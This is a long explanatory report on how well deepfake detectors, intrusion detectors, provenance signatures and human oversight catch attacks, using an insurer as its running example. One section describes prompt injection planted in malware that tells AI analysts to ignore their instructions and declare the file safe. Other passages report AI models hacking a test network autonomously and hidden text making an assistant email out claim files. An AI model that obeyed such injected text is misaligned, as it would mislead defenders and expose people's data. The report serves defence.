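| Images | 45% | 82% | 71% |

The falls are worse than they look, because a detector that drops from 1 to 0.5 has lost all its ability to tell real from fake. The audio detector AASIST dropped from 1.00 on its original test to 0.43. (The scores listed for the three video detectors work out at an average fall of about 41%, not 50%, but none of them scored above 0.63.)

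Retraining helped a lot with audio and video. When Chandra and colleagues trained the audio detector AASIST on 60% of the new material, it scored 0.91 on the rest. A retrained open video detector reached 75% accuracy, close to the best commercial tool. Chandra and colleagues suggest that commercial tools may do better mainly because they are trained on better data. Some weaknesses remained after retraining. Background music, which is common in deepfakes, lowered the accuracy of the audio detectors by about 18%.

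No commercial tool reached the 90% accuracy that the study attributes to forensic experts. The researchers inferred that figure because trained labellers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items that two of them checked. They didn't test any experts against known answers, and two labellers can agree and both be wrong. The labellers could also search for the original recording, which the detectors couldn't do, and the study left out items they couldn't settle. Experts are probably better than the tools, but much of their advantage may come from investigating a recording's origin.

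### Detection in 2026

Those results describe the fakes and tools of 2024. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published detectors on videos from seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. The collection has 271 real and 2,420 generated clips, each showing one person speaking for five seconds. The detectors' AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier collection of face swaps and animated faces. For the two detectors examined more closely, AUC was about 0.22 lower on videos from commercial generators than on videos from open ones.

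All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, so the test mainly shows how detectors perform without retraining. One of them, Effort, scored 0.44. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) lists a score of 0.90 for the same method on a different collection, which has videos from 31 generators. The higher score probably reflects training on more suitable videos, although the collections also differ in content.

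The results for still images are similar. In *LAION-Mobile* (2026), twelve detectors had an AUC between 0.42 and 0.62 on a recent set of 10,000 images. Five of them scored reliably below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the fakes as *less* likely to be fake than the real photographs. At a false positive rate of 5%, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested 36 systems on the same 100 images, which they had chosen to be difficult. The five commercial tools had the best typical result, followed by seven language models that accept images and then 24 open detectors, though some open detectors beat most of the language models. Because 79 of the images were fake, a program that called everything fake would have been 79% accurate, so the researchers ranked the systems by a measure that gives such a program a score of zero. Only 21 images were real, so a single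 mistake on one of them changes a tool's false positive rate by almost five percentage points.

Matthew Wright, who leads a deepfake-detection project at the Rochester Institute of Technology, calls the best commercial tools "so-so" in the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Experts warn of political campaigns made fake by AI* (2026).

### Real photographs that tools call fake

*Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a test of five commercial tools for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test used 15 news photographs of the war between the United States and Iran, plus two versions of each that the researchers edited with AI. One version only improved the lighting and blurred the background, while the other changed the photograph's meaning, for instance by adding smoke over a nuclear site. The table shows how many images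 of each kind the tools labeled AI-generated.

| Tool | Real photographs, of 15 | Lightly edited, of 15 | Meaning changed, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

(For Hive, NewsGuard gives both nine images and a rate of 73.33%, which would be 11.)

Hive and Sightengine never flagged a real photograph, but they also missed the most misleading edits. Fifteen images are too few to rank the tools, and NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each. Still, the tools gave conflicting results on 35 of the 45 images, so checking with a second tool will often not settle whether an image is real.

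An AI tool changed the lightly edited pictures, but they still show what happened, and no detector can settle whether they should count as fake. The insurer wants to know whether the ceiling is wet, and a detector that reacts to any AI editing would flag an honest policyholder's photo because a phone had brightened it. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, resizing, blur and unusual lighting can also cause false alarms, and photos taken in a flooded cellar are likely to have several of these.

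### How well people do

Shykula and colleagues also showed their videos to people, without sound. The viewers recognised 52.6% of the generated videos and 76.0% of the real ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, though not reliably. The researchers call the first figure near chance, but someone who was guessing would call real and generated videos fake equally often, and these viewers called only 24% of the real ones fake. The generated videos were also harder to spot than older fakes, since people caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two earlier collections.

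Generated portraits can be even harder to tell from real ones. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, ordinary participants did worse than chance because they tended to mistake the generated faces for real ones. Even super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, performed at about chance.

Training people to spot glitches, such as a misshapen ear, helped both groups in the super-recogniser study, but Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* notes that such clues can disappear with a software update. Training can also make people too suspicious. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, which had 184 participants, a short session raised accuracy by 3.69 percentage points but made people worse at recognising real faces.

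### Training people on whole faces

Dawel, George and colleagues tried a different approach in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (PNAS, June 2026). Generators learn from huge numbers of faces, so their output tends to be close to the average face. Generated faces are usually more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, but less distinctive, expressive and memorable. Untrained people notice these differences but often draw the wrong conclusion, for example by treating an odd-looking face as the fake.

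In *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, Yildirim (2026) describes a study in which 45 participants went through six blocks of 96 tasks. In each task, they learned whether a face was real or generated and rated it on a quality such as symmetry. Nobody told them how these qualities differed between real and generated faces, so they had to work that out from the examples.

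In *People can learn to spot AI faces*, Dawel, Mah and colleagues tested participants before and after the training, using faces that hadn't appeared in it. In one test, participants had to pick the only generated face out of three. Their average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, compared with 33% for guessing. Every participant improved. A control study ruled out practice at the test as the cause, and a team in Canada got equally strong results with other participants. The training also worked online.

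All the generated faces came from one program, StyleGAN3, and the researchers don't yet know whether the skill carries over to other generators or how long it lasts. The University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes a separate study in which a session of 15 to 20 minutes taught similar clues directly. In tests with more than 600 participants, the session raised performance from below chance to above it, and the effect was still there 20 days later. The session also reduced false alarms.

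These studies are of limited use to the insurer mainly because they used still portraits of invented people. A deepfake of a real manager copies that manager's distinctive features, so an unusually average face is no longer a useful clue. The test with three faces was also easier than real work in one respect, because participants knew that exactly one face was fake.

### Signed records of origin

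Software can record where a file came from when someone creates it, instead of looking for signs of a fake later. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes a standard for such records. A camera or AI generator that follows the standard calculates a hash, a short number derived from the picture's data. It stores the hash in the file, along with details such as the device or program used, and signs this record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody changes the picture afterwards, it no longer matches the hash, and they can't sign a new record in the original maker's name without the secret key.

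The record is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the picture. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, so the new file has no record. Most genuine photographs don't have one, so a missing record doesn't prove that a picture is fake. Nor does a valid record prove that a scene is real, because a camera will correctly sign a picture of a deepfake on a screen as a photograph.

The insurer could ask policyholders to send the original file from their phone and treat a valid camera record as evidence for the claim. It couldn't reasonably reject the claims of everyone whose phone doesn't make such records.

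### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is a signal in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID adds one that people can't perceive when its generators produce an image. The principle is easiest to see in a simpler scheme. Take a picture with a million pixels and a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each of them at random. The generator adds the pattern to the picture, which changes each pixel's brightness by one step out of 255. To check a picture, the detector multiplies each pixel's difference from the average brightness by its number in the pattern, and adds up the results. If the pixels typically differ from the average by about 50 steps, the sums are roughly:

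watermark: 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000

chance variation: √1,000,000 × 50 = 50,000

The watermark's signal is 20 times as strong as the variation expected by chance. Cropping the picture to a quarter of its size reduces this ratio to 10, provided the detector can identify which part of the pattern remains. If heavy compression or editing removes 95% of the added signal, the ratio falls to 1, and the detector can't distinguish the watermark from chance. SynthID uses trained models instead of a fixed pattern, but it faces the same tradeoff, because a stronger signal survives more editing and is also easier to see.

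A watermark can't help identify output from a generator that doesn't add one. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that both signed records and watermarks depend on voluntary adoption and can't identify the huge amount of unmarked material already in circulation. People who run an open generator on their own computer can often switch the watermark off. A watermark can also mislead people about a real event, because a generator may add one to a genuine photograph when someone uses it to brighten the image.

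### Labels that chatbots ignore

Many people now check a suspicious picture by asking a chatbot. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how well this works. Its researchers used AI tools to make false election material, such as a picture of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, and then asked popular chatbots whether it was authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, adds in an interview that some chatbots made up an event or a photographer as the source of the fake (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

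Making a picture doesn't teach a model to recognise one, and a chatbot normally has no access to pictures it made in other conversations. Chatbots could check the file for a label marking the image as generated, but most don't. California has required large AI companies to put such labels in generated images since August 2026. When the Brennan Center repeated its test after that, the chatbots still failed to spot generated images, except for Gemini, which read the labels and improved, according to Hendrix's interview with Norden. Gemini also gave more cautious answers when it found no label.

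California's law doesn't require a company to make its labels readable by other companies' tools, so ChatGPT may be unable to read a label from Gemini even if it checks for one. Visible labels are no more dependable. By October, Gemini had stopped adding the visible watermark it put on images in the spring. One version of ChatGPT would not produce a fake government memo without marking it as fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request. OpenAI has since fixed this.

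### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer AI generators in the Union to make their output detectable as artificial. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, new duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and all providers had until 2 December to make their content detectable in some way. That deadline has just passed, so there is little evidence yet of how well companies are complying. The 82 companies that signed the relevant part of a voluntary code of practice have also promised to build a detector for their own output.

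Before the December deadline, Indicator and the human-rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven seemed to have no public detector of their own. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image made with its own generator. The EU rule should make fakes from ordinary commercial products easier to identify, but a fraudster can choose a generator whose maker ignores the rule.

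### Real recordings dismissed as fake

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, it becomes easier to deny a genuine recording. A public figure can avoid responsibility by calling a real recording artificial, an advantage commonly known as the "liar's dividend", according to the Southern Maryland Chronicle. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery, estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. The figure is hard to check, but anyone who believes it has little reason to trust an embarrassing video over a politician's denial.

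Detectors can make this worse by appearing to support a false claim that a real recording is fake. During the war with Iran, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that he was dead or badly injured. Blachez and colleagues report that users ran the video through the detector Hive, which gave a 96.9% probability that it was AI-generated, and presented the result as proof of his death. Other pictures and videos of the café eventually confirmed that the video was real. A filter or light edit seems to have blurred the background slightly and misled the detector.

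An insurer that rejects claims because of a detector's score could wrongly reject an honest policyholder, who has no way to contest the score. If the detector flags a photograph of a flooded cellar as fake, the insurer should send someone to look at the cellar.

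## Why do AI-based detectors miss attacks they have not seen before?

Deepfake detectors often fail on fakes from a new generator, and intrusion detectors, which look for attackers on company networks, often fail on new kinds of attack. The attackers who stole from Binance controlled several of its computers for nine days before the theft. An intrusion detector is supposed to raise an alarm during such a period. It scores network events, such as connections, logins or new programs. Most of what it can recognise depends on the examples its developers had when they built it.

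### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature is an exact description of a known attack, such as a run of bytes that occurs in one piece of malware. Software compares files and network traffic with a list of signatures, and a match usually indicates a real attack. But somebody has to find and describe the attack first, and an attacker can sometimes avoid a match by changing a few bytes.

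A classifier trained on known attacks is more flexible than signature matching. It learns which combinations of features separate harmless events from hostile ones, using examples that people have labelled. It can recognise a variant that matches no signature because the variant still resembles the known attacks.

An anomaly detector trains only on normal activity and raises an alarm when activity is unusual enough. It needs no examples of attacks, so in theory it should detect a new attack as easily as an old one.

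In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is good at finding things that resemble past examples and much worse at finding things that resemble none of them. A spam filter works well because it has plenty of examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity, and its developers have to assume that these cover nearly everything normal. Network traffic varies too much for that assumption to be safe. Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that an unusual event needn't be hostile. An insurance clerk who downloads 1,000 claim files in an evening could be stealing them or preparing for an audit.

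### Leaving a family of attacks out of training

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) measured how much worse detectors do on types of attack they have not seen before. The study used a public collection of network traffic recorded over five days in 2017. Each record, called a flow, summarises one connection in 82 numbers, such as its duration and the size of the packets in each direction. After cleaning, the collection had about 1.4 million harmless flows and 280,000 hostile ones.

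Zaro sorted the attacks into six families. Denial-of-service (DoS) attacks overload a server, and distributed ones (DDoS) do it from many computers at once. Port scans look for services that an attacker could exploit, and brute-force attacks guess passwords. Botnet traffic comes from infected computers under an attacker's control. Web attacks send hostile input to a website.

The experiment compared four detectors. Random forest and XGBoost each combine many decision trees, while 1D-CNN and FT-Transformer are small neural networks. For each detector, Zaro set the threshold so that about 1% of harmless flows would raise an alarm.

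Zaro imitated a new kind of attack by training the detectors on harmless traffic and five of the six attack families, then testing them on the sixth. Zaro repeated this, leaving out each family in turn. The network, the features and the rule for setting the threshold stayed the same, so the missing family should explain most of any fall in detection. The table gives the share of hostile flows that each detector caught, averaged over five runs with different random samples.

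| Test | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known attacks, altered to avoid detection | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Unseen DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Unseen port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Unseen brute force | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
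| Unseen botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Unseen web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the six unseen families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

All four detectors caught DDoS attacks without having trained on any, probably because these attacks resemble the DoS attacks in their training data. This fits Sommer and Paxson's argument. But when the neural networks were trained on DDoS attacks and not DoS attacks, they missed about 96% of DoS flows despite the resemblance.

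The averages give each attack family equal weight, although the web-attack test had only 32 flows per run and the DoS test had 5,000. Weighting by number of flows raises the four averages to 85.1%, 70.0%, 37.0% and 37.1%, which are still well below the rates for known attacks.

Detection of unseen attacks also depended heavily on luck. FT-Transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The runs differed only in the random sample of training data and the model's random starting point. A company that buys one trained detector gets the result of one such run, and it can't tell from the detector's performance on known attacks whether that run was a lucky one.

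### Altered attacks and new attacks

Real examples of new attacks are scarce, so researchers sometimes test detectors on artificial ones made by altering known attacks. Zaro originally planned to do this and added unseen attack families only as a check, but the two tests gave such different results that the difference became the subject of the study.

The altered flows were adversarial examples made from numbers instead of pixels. Zaro let the simulated attacker change 42 of the 82 numbers, mainly those that depend on what the attacker's computer sends and when. The attacker could not change the victim's replies. Under the main limit, a typical number could roughly double.

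Within that limit, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks. For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro also used an exact search on a sample of flows to prove that at least 99.8% of them could not have avoided the alarm through any permitted change. The neural networks were less stable. When a typical number could change fivefold, 1D-CNN's detection rate fell to 18.7% and FT-Transformer's to 66.7%.

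These high scores predicted little about new attacks. Random forest and XGBoost were equally good at catching altered attacks, but random forest caught nearly twice as many unseen ones. Results on altered attacks probably don't carry over to new ones because an altered attack stays close to its original. Suppose a detector has learned that hostile connections send many packets per second. An attacker who halves the rate may still be well above the detector's threshold, but one who tries a password every few minutes is far below it, and nothing in the training data would have moved the threshold that low.

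A supplier that tests its detector only on altered attacks could therefore truthfully report a 99.7% detection rate even if the detector misses most new attacks. The insurer should ask for results on attack families that the supplier left out of training.

### Why anomaly detectors did worse

Zaro also tested two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless flows. An isolation forest divides the data at random and measures how quickly each flow is separated from the rest. An autoencoder compresses each flow and reconstructs it, making larger errors on flows unlike those it was trained on. At the same false positive rate of 1%, the isolation forest caught an average of 10.5% of the attacks in each family, and the autoencoder caught 4.6%.

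Both detectors had a high average AUC, 0.88 for the isolation forest and 0.90 for the autoencoder, where guessing would give 0.5. But to raise an alarm at this threshold, an attack has to score higher than 99% of harmless flows, not just a typical one. Networks carry many odd but harmless connections, such as a large overnight backup or a printer that keeps retrying a failed job. Most of the attacks were stranger than ordinary traffic but less strange than these connections. XGBoost had the same problem with unseen port scans, detecting only 10% of them despite an AUC of 0.949.

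Neither anomaly detector caught any of the brute-force attacks. Each password guess produces a short connection much like an ordinary login, and the number of attempts reveals the attack. A detector that evaluates each connection separately therefore has little evidence to use, though a simple rule that counts failed logins might catch the attack.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a detector that catches a new attack may bury it among false alarms. The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, the share of all events that really are attacks:

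share of alarms that are real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

Suppose the insurer's network produces a million events a day and 100 of them belong to attacks of a new kind. The detector raises an alarm for 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which makes 9,999 false alarms. If it detects attacks at XGBoost's average rate for unseen families, it also flags about 40 of the 100 attack events, so only about one alarm in 250 is real. The table shows what happens when one of the two rates changes.

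| Detection rate | False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.2% | 1% | 40 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 76.2% | 1% | 76 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 40.2% | 0.01% | 40 | 100 | 29% |
| 40.2% | 0.001% | 40 | 10 | 80% |

Even a detector that caught every attack would still raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more, but the last two rows are optimistic because reaching those rates requires a higher threshold, which would also make the detector miss more attacks.

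Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers wrote a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of the alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person in charge to start ignoring them. Axelsson also thought faster computers would make the problem worse, because they would produce more harmless records without a matching increase in attacks.

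A test with too large a share of attacks can make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. The insurer tested its email detector on 200 hostile messages and 1,000 harmless ones. With the threshold at 0.6, it caught 160 of the hostile messages and stopped 20 harmless ones, so 89% of its alarms were real. If only one in 1,000 of the emails the insurer actually receives is hostile, the same detection and false positive rates would give a very different result. Among 100,000 emails, the detector would catch 80 hostile ones and stop 1,998 harmless ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be real.

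### What the 2017 recordings can show

Zaro's percentages come from one set of recordings and could be quite different on a real network. Other researchers had found many errors in the original collection, so Zaro used a corrected version and also removed about 385,000 exact duplicates, which a detector could have memorised. Near-duplicates remained. Zaro also split the flows at random between training and test data, so flows from a single attack could end up in both. The rates of nearly 100% for known attacks are therefore upper limits.

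This flaw doesn't affect the unseen families in the same way, because they were entirely missing from training. The flaw probably makes the gap between known and unseen attacks look larger than it would be in practice.

Some of the altered attacks may also be unrealistic, because Zaro changed the summary numbers and not the underlying traffic. Most of the altered flows contained contradictions, such as a data rate that didn't match the amount of data and the duration. Correcting these contradictions left the results almost unchanged, but some of the flows may still be impossible to produce on a real network.

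Zaro repeated the experiment with three of the detectors on a second dataset from the same series, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. On average, random forest detected 83.3% of attacks from unseen families, XGBoost 71.0% and 1D-CNN 28.5%. The two tree-based detectors did much better than in the first experiment, although they again missed most port scans and many web attacks. It seems safe to conclude that detectors do worse on new families than on known ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and the data. All four detectors were fairly small, and larger neural networks might do better.

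### Drift

A detector can also become less accurate without a new attack, because normal or hostile inputs change over time. This is called drift. After a storm, the insurer's customers might upload ten times as many photographs as usual. A new AI assistant might start searching claim files at three in the morning. Both changes are harmless, but if the detector was trained the month before, its training data would include no examples of either.

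Zaro measured this on a small scale by training three of the detectors on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and testing them on the latest 30%.

| Detector | False positive rate (target 1%) | Known attacks caught | Unseen families caught, random split | Unseen families caught, later traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.6% | 99.5% | 76.2% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 1.4% | 99.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
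| 1D-CNN | 1.6% | 96.2% | 25.8% | 18.2% |

On a network with a million events a day, a rise in the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.6% means about 6,000 extra false alarms a day. The fall in detection is harder to interpret because splitting the data by time also leaves fewer near-duplicates shared between the training and test data, which would lower the scores even without drift. The data cover only five days, so the rise in false alarms happened within days, but the experiment can't show what happens over months or years.

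Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *ACORN-IDS*, simulated larger changes. They sorted harmless traffic into groups of similar records and presented the groups one after another, as if the network's normal activity kept changing. Four anomaly detectors trained only on the first group got steadily worse. The experiment shows that drift can make a detector less accurate if nobody updates it, but the researchers created the changes themselves, so it doesn't show how quickly real networks drift.

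The usual remedy is to retrain the detector on recent traffic, but if an intruder is already active, the detector may learn to treat the intruder's traffic as normal.

### What "zero-day" means

Companies that sell detectors often promise protection against "zero-day attacks". In security, the term usually means an attack that exploits a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so has had zero days to repair. Many papers on detectors instead use it for a type of attack that was missing from the training data. Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026), in *Zero Day Attacks*, argue that confusing the two meanings leads people to overestimate what detectors can do.

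One study examined 42 zero-day incidents from a four-year period, along with two public databases of 380 and 892 records. In the 380-record database, which is Google's, about 71% of the vulnerabilities were memory-corruption errors, which let an attacker overwrite parts of a program's memory. All 42 incidents involved an unknown vulnerability, but the attackers' actions after getting in were mostly familiar.

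Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that writes log messages. An attacker could send a server a specially worded text, and when the server logged it, the software could fetch and run a program from another computer. Making a server run an outsider's program is one of the oldest aims in hacking, but this way of doing it was new. The flaw had existed for more than eight years when it became public in 2021, and Jibunoh and colleagues know of no report that a machine-learning detector had found it. Soon after the announcement, several security companies could detect variants of the attack.

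The researchers' choice of data guarantees that every record involves a vulnerability that attackers exploited before it was public, because the two databases list no other kind. Their claim that the behaviour was familiar is more informative, but it rests mainly on their own reading of the 42 incidents.

If they are right, the insurer has less reason to worry than they suggest. Suppose an intruder enters through an unknown flaw in the mail server, then scans the network and starts guessing passwords. No signature exists for the initial attack, but a classifier trained on many examples of port scans and password guessing could still recognise the next steps. An attacker can also use an old, well-known flaw and then behave in a way that no detector has been trained on. Zaro's experiment tested new behaviour, so we can infer little from its low detection rates about attacks that exploit new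 vulnerabilities but produce familiar traffic.

Detection may still come too late, because an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw might need only a few minutes to copy the files. Some attacks also produce no unusual traffic. If a fault in the insurer's website let any customer open another customer's claim by changing a number in the address, each request would look like a normal visit.

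### Learning from known attacks and normal traffic together

Some newer detectors are designed to combine the strengths of classifiers and anomaly detectors. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called CLAD on harmless traffic and known attacks. The network turns each flow into a list of numbers. Training moves harmless flows close together and pushes known attacks away from them, but it doesn't require the attacks to resemble one another. A new flow is scored by its distance from the centre of the harmless group, so a flow can raise an alarm without resembling any known attack.

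CLAD was tested on another corrected version of the 2017 recordings, with two types of attack left out of training. The table gives each detector's false positive rate when it is set to catch 95% of the attacks, so lower is better.

| Detector | Heartbleed | SQL injection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | 0.73% | 0.33% | 0.53% |
| DUAD, the best anomaly detector on average | 1.93% | 21.9% | 11.9% |
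| DAE-LR, another anomaly detector | 0.08% | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary neural network classifier | 99.4% | 0.55% | 50.0% |

In the example with a million events, CLAD would raise about 5,300 false alarms, compared with about 119,000 for DUAD. Even so, fewer than one in 50 of CLAD's alarms would be real.

CLAD did well on both attacks, while each of the others failed on at least one. The ordinary classifier handled SQL injection nearly as well, probably because its training data still included other web attacks. Zaro's test was harder in this respect because it removed all web attacks at once. There is little evidence on Heartbleed, an attack that makes a server reveal parts of its memory. Zaro left it out because the cleaned data contained only 11 such flows.

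Even so, DAE-LR's result on Heartbleed fits poorly with the description by Jibunoh and colleagues. They list Heartbleed among the attacks that often look statistically normal, but it stood out clearly in these recordings.

Zaro tried a simpler combination, training random forest and XGBoost to classify attacks by family and also raising an alarm when a model's confidence that a flow was harmless was too low. The average detection rate for unseen families rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost but fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for random forest.

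A company can also run several detectors. Suppose three detectors each catch 40% of new attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. If the company acted on an alarm from any of them, it would catch 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, of the attacks, but the false positive rate would rise to nearly 3%. If it instead required two particular detectors to agree, the false positive rate would fall to 0.01% and the detection rate to 16%. In practice, detectors trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks, so the gain from adding more is usually smaller.

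### Detectors that keep learning

Another approach is to keep updating the detector as traffic changes. ACORN-IDS, built by Fuhrman and colleagues, starts with a small set of traffic known to be harmless and a much larger unlabelled stream. It sorts the stream into clusters of similar records. Any cluster that contains some of the known harmless traffic counts as normal, and the rest count as suspicious. A neural network learns to separate the two groups, and a separate step measures how far each new record is from normal. The system also stores up to 10,000 older records of each kind and trains on them again so it doesn't forget what it learned earlier.

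The researchers tested ACORN-IDS on five collections of traffic, divided into stages with different attacks in each. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are real. When normal traffic stayed the same, ACORN-IDS averaged 52.6% on attacks from stages it hadn't reached yet. The two earlier systems in that test that also keep learning, ADCN and LwF, scored 33.2% and 45.0%. The paper's headline gain of 58% is relative to ADCN, and the gain over LwF is only 17%.

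When normal traffic also changed, ACORN-IDS scored 57.2% on future attacks, slightly below the 58.7% of SLAD, an ordinary anomaly detector that the researchers refitted after every stage. ACORN-IDS did better once its training had reached the attacks, and its average score at the end of training was about 18% higher than the next-best method's. For attacks that are still unknown, regularly refitting a simpler detector may work just as well.

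These scores would be much lower on a real network. Attacks make up between 7% and 49% of the records in the five collections, compared with 0.01% in the example with a million events. The researchers also chose a threshold with an expected false positive rate of about 2.3%, which would produce about 23,000 false alarms a day in that example. And if an intruder's traffic falls into the same cluster as harmless traffic, ACORN-IDS will treat the intruder's traffic as normal while learning.

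### Text written for AI analysts

Security teams increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files and explain what they do. This creates a new way to avoid detection, because the model reads everything in the file, including text that the program doesn't need in order to run. A malware author can add a sentence telling any AI system that the file is safe. This is a form of prompt injection, like the text for an AI reviewer that Unit 42 found hidden in a scam advertisement.

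In June 2025, the security company Check Point described malware containing an instruction for AI models to ignore their earlier instructions and report that no malware was present. The instruction didn't work on the models Check Point tried. The malware seemed to be an unfinished experiment, but later malware authors can test their wording on the same commercial models that defenders use.

Such text can help an attacker even if the model never calls the file safe. It could distract the model with a long irrelevant task or make it refuse to continue, and the file might then pass if the surrounding software treats a missing answer as harmless. The insurer can reduce the risk by having the software hold any file the model fails to assess and never letting the model's verdict cancel an alarm from another detector. The insurer can also run the file on an isolated computer and record its behavior,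 since a sentence in the file can't change which data the program tries to steal. An instruction addressed to an AI system is also good evidence that a file is malicious, because ordinary software rarely contains one.

### New flaws found by AI

Attackers may soon have many more unknown vulnerabilities to exploit. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, using routes they found through original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed in every attempt.

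The fastest successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test favoured the models because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking and a setup error gave them a head start. No security team was watching the network either, so the result doesn't show whether a detector would have noticed the attack or whether anyone could have stopped it in time.

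Tests on real products support the same conclusion. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, models looked for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

A larger supply of new vulnerabilities makes signatures less useful, because defenders can't write one for a flaw that only the attacker knows. The effect on detectors that monitor behaviour is less certain. After getting in, an AI attacker might use familiar methods that a trained classifier could recognise, or it might try many variations until one scores below the classifier's alert threshold.

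Jibunoh and colleagues conclude that defenders should put more effort into finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. They point to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Smaller organisations can also search their own systems for flaws. AISI spent two weeks using a range of models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform, and fixed several real problems. The insurer could run the same kind of search on its mail server and claims software, so that its detectors no longer have to catch attacks that exploit the flaws it repairs.

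## What can human oversight catch?

With many AI agents and most detectors, a person makes the final decision. At the insurer, a claims handler clicks "approve" before the assistant queues a payment, and a security analyst reads the network alarms. How much protection this adds depends on what these people can see when they decide and how many decisions they make in a day.

### Before, during and after

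With approval, the software waits for a person to agree before it acts. With monitoring, a person watches the system as it runs and can interrupt it. With review, a person checks logs or finished work afterwards. The table shows what each could do against some of the attacks on the insurer.

| Attack | Approval | Monitoring | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes the assistant email out claim files | Stops it if the handler notices the outside address | Usually too slow for a single email | Can't get the files back, but can prevent a repeat |
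| An altered photograph of a dry ceiling | Stops it if an employee looks at the photograph | Little help, because the claim looks ordinary | May help to recover the money |
| A cloned voice asks for a payment | Stops it if the approver calls a known number | Little help | May recover the money if the bank hears quickly |
| An intruder spends nine days on the network | Little help if the intruder controls an approver's computer | The best chance of stopping it | Shows what the intruder took |
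| A customer extracts training data by asking questions | No separate action to approve | Can spot thousands of similar questions | Shows what the model revealed |

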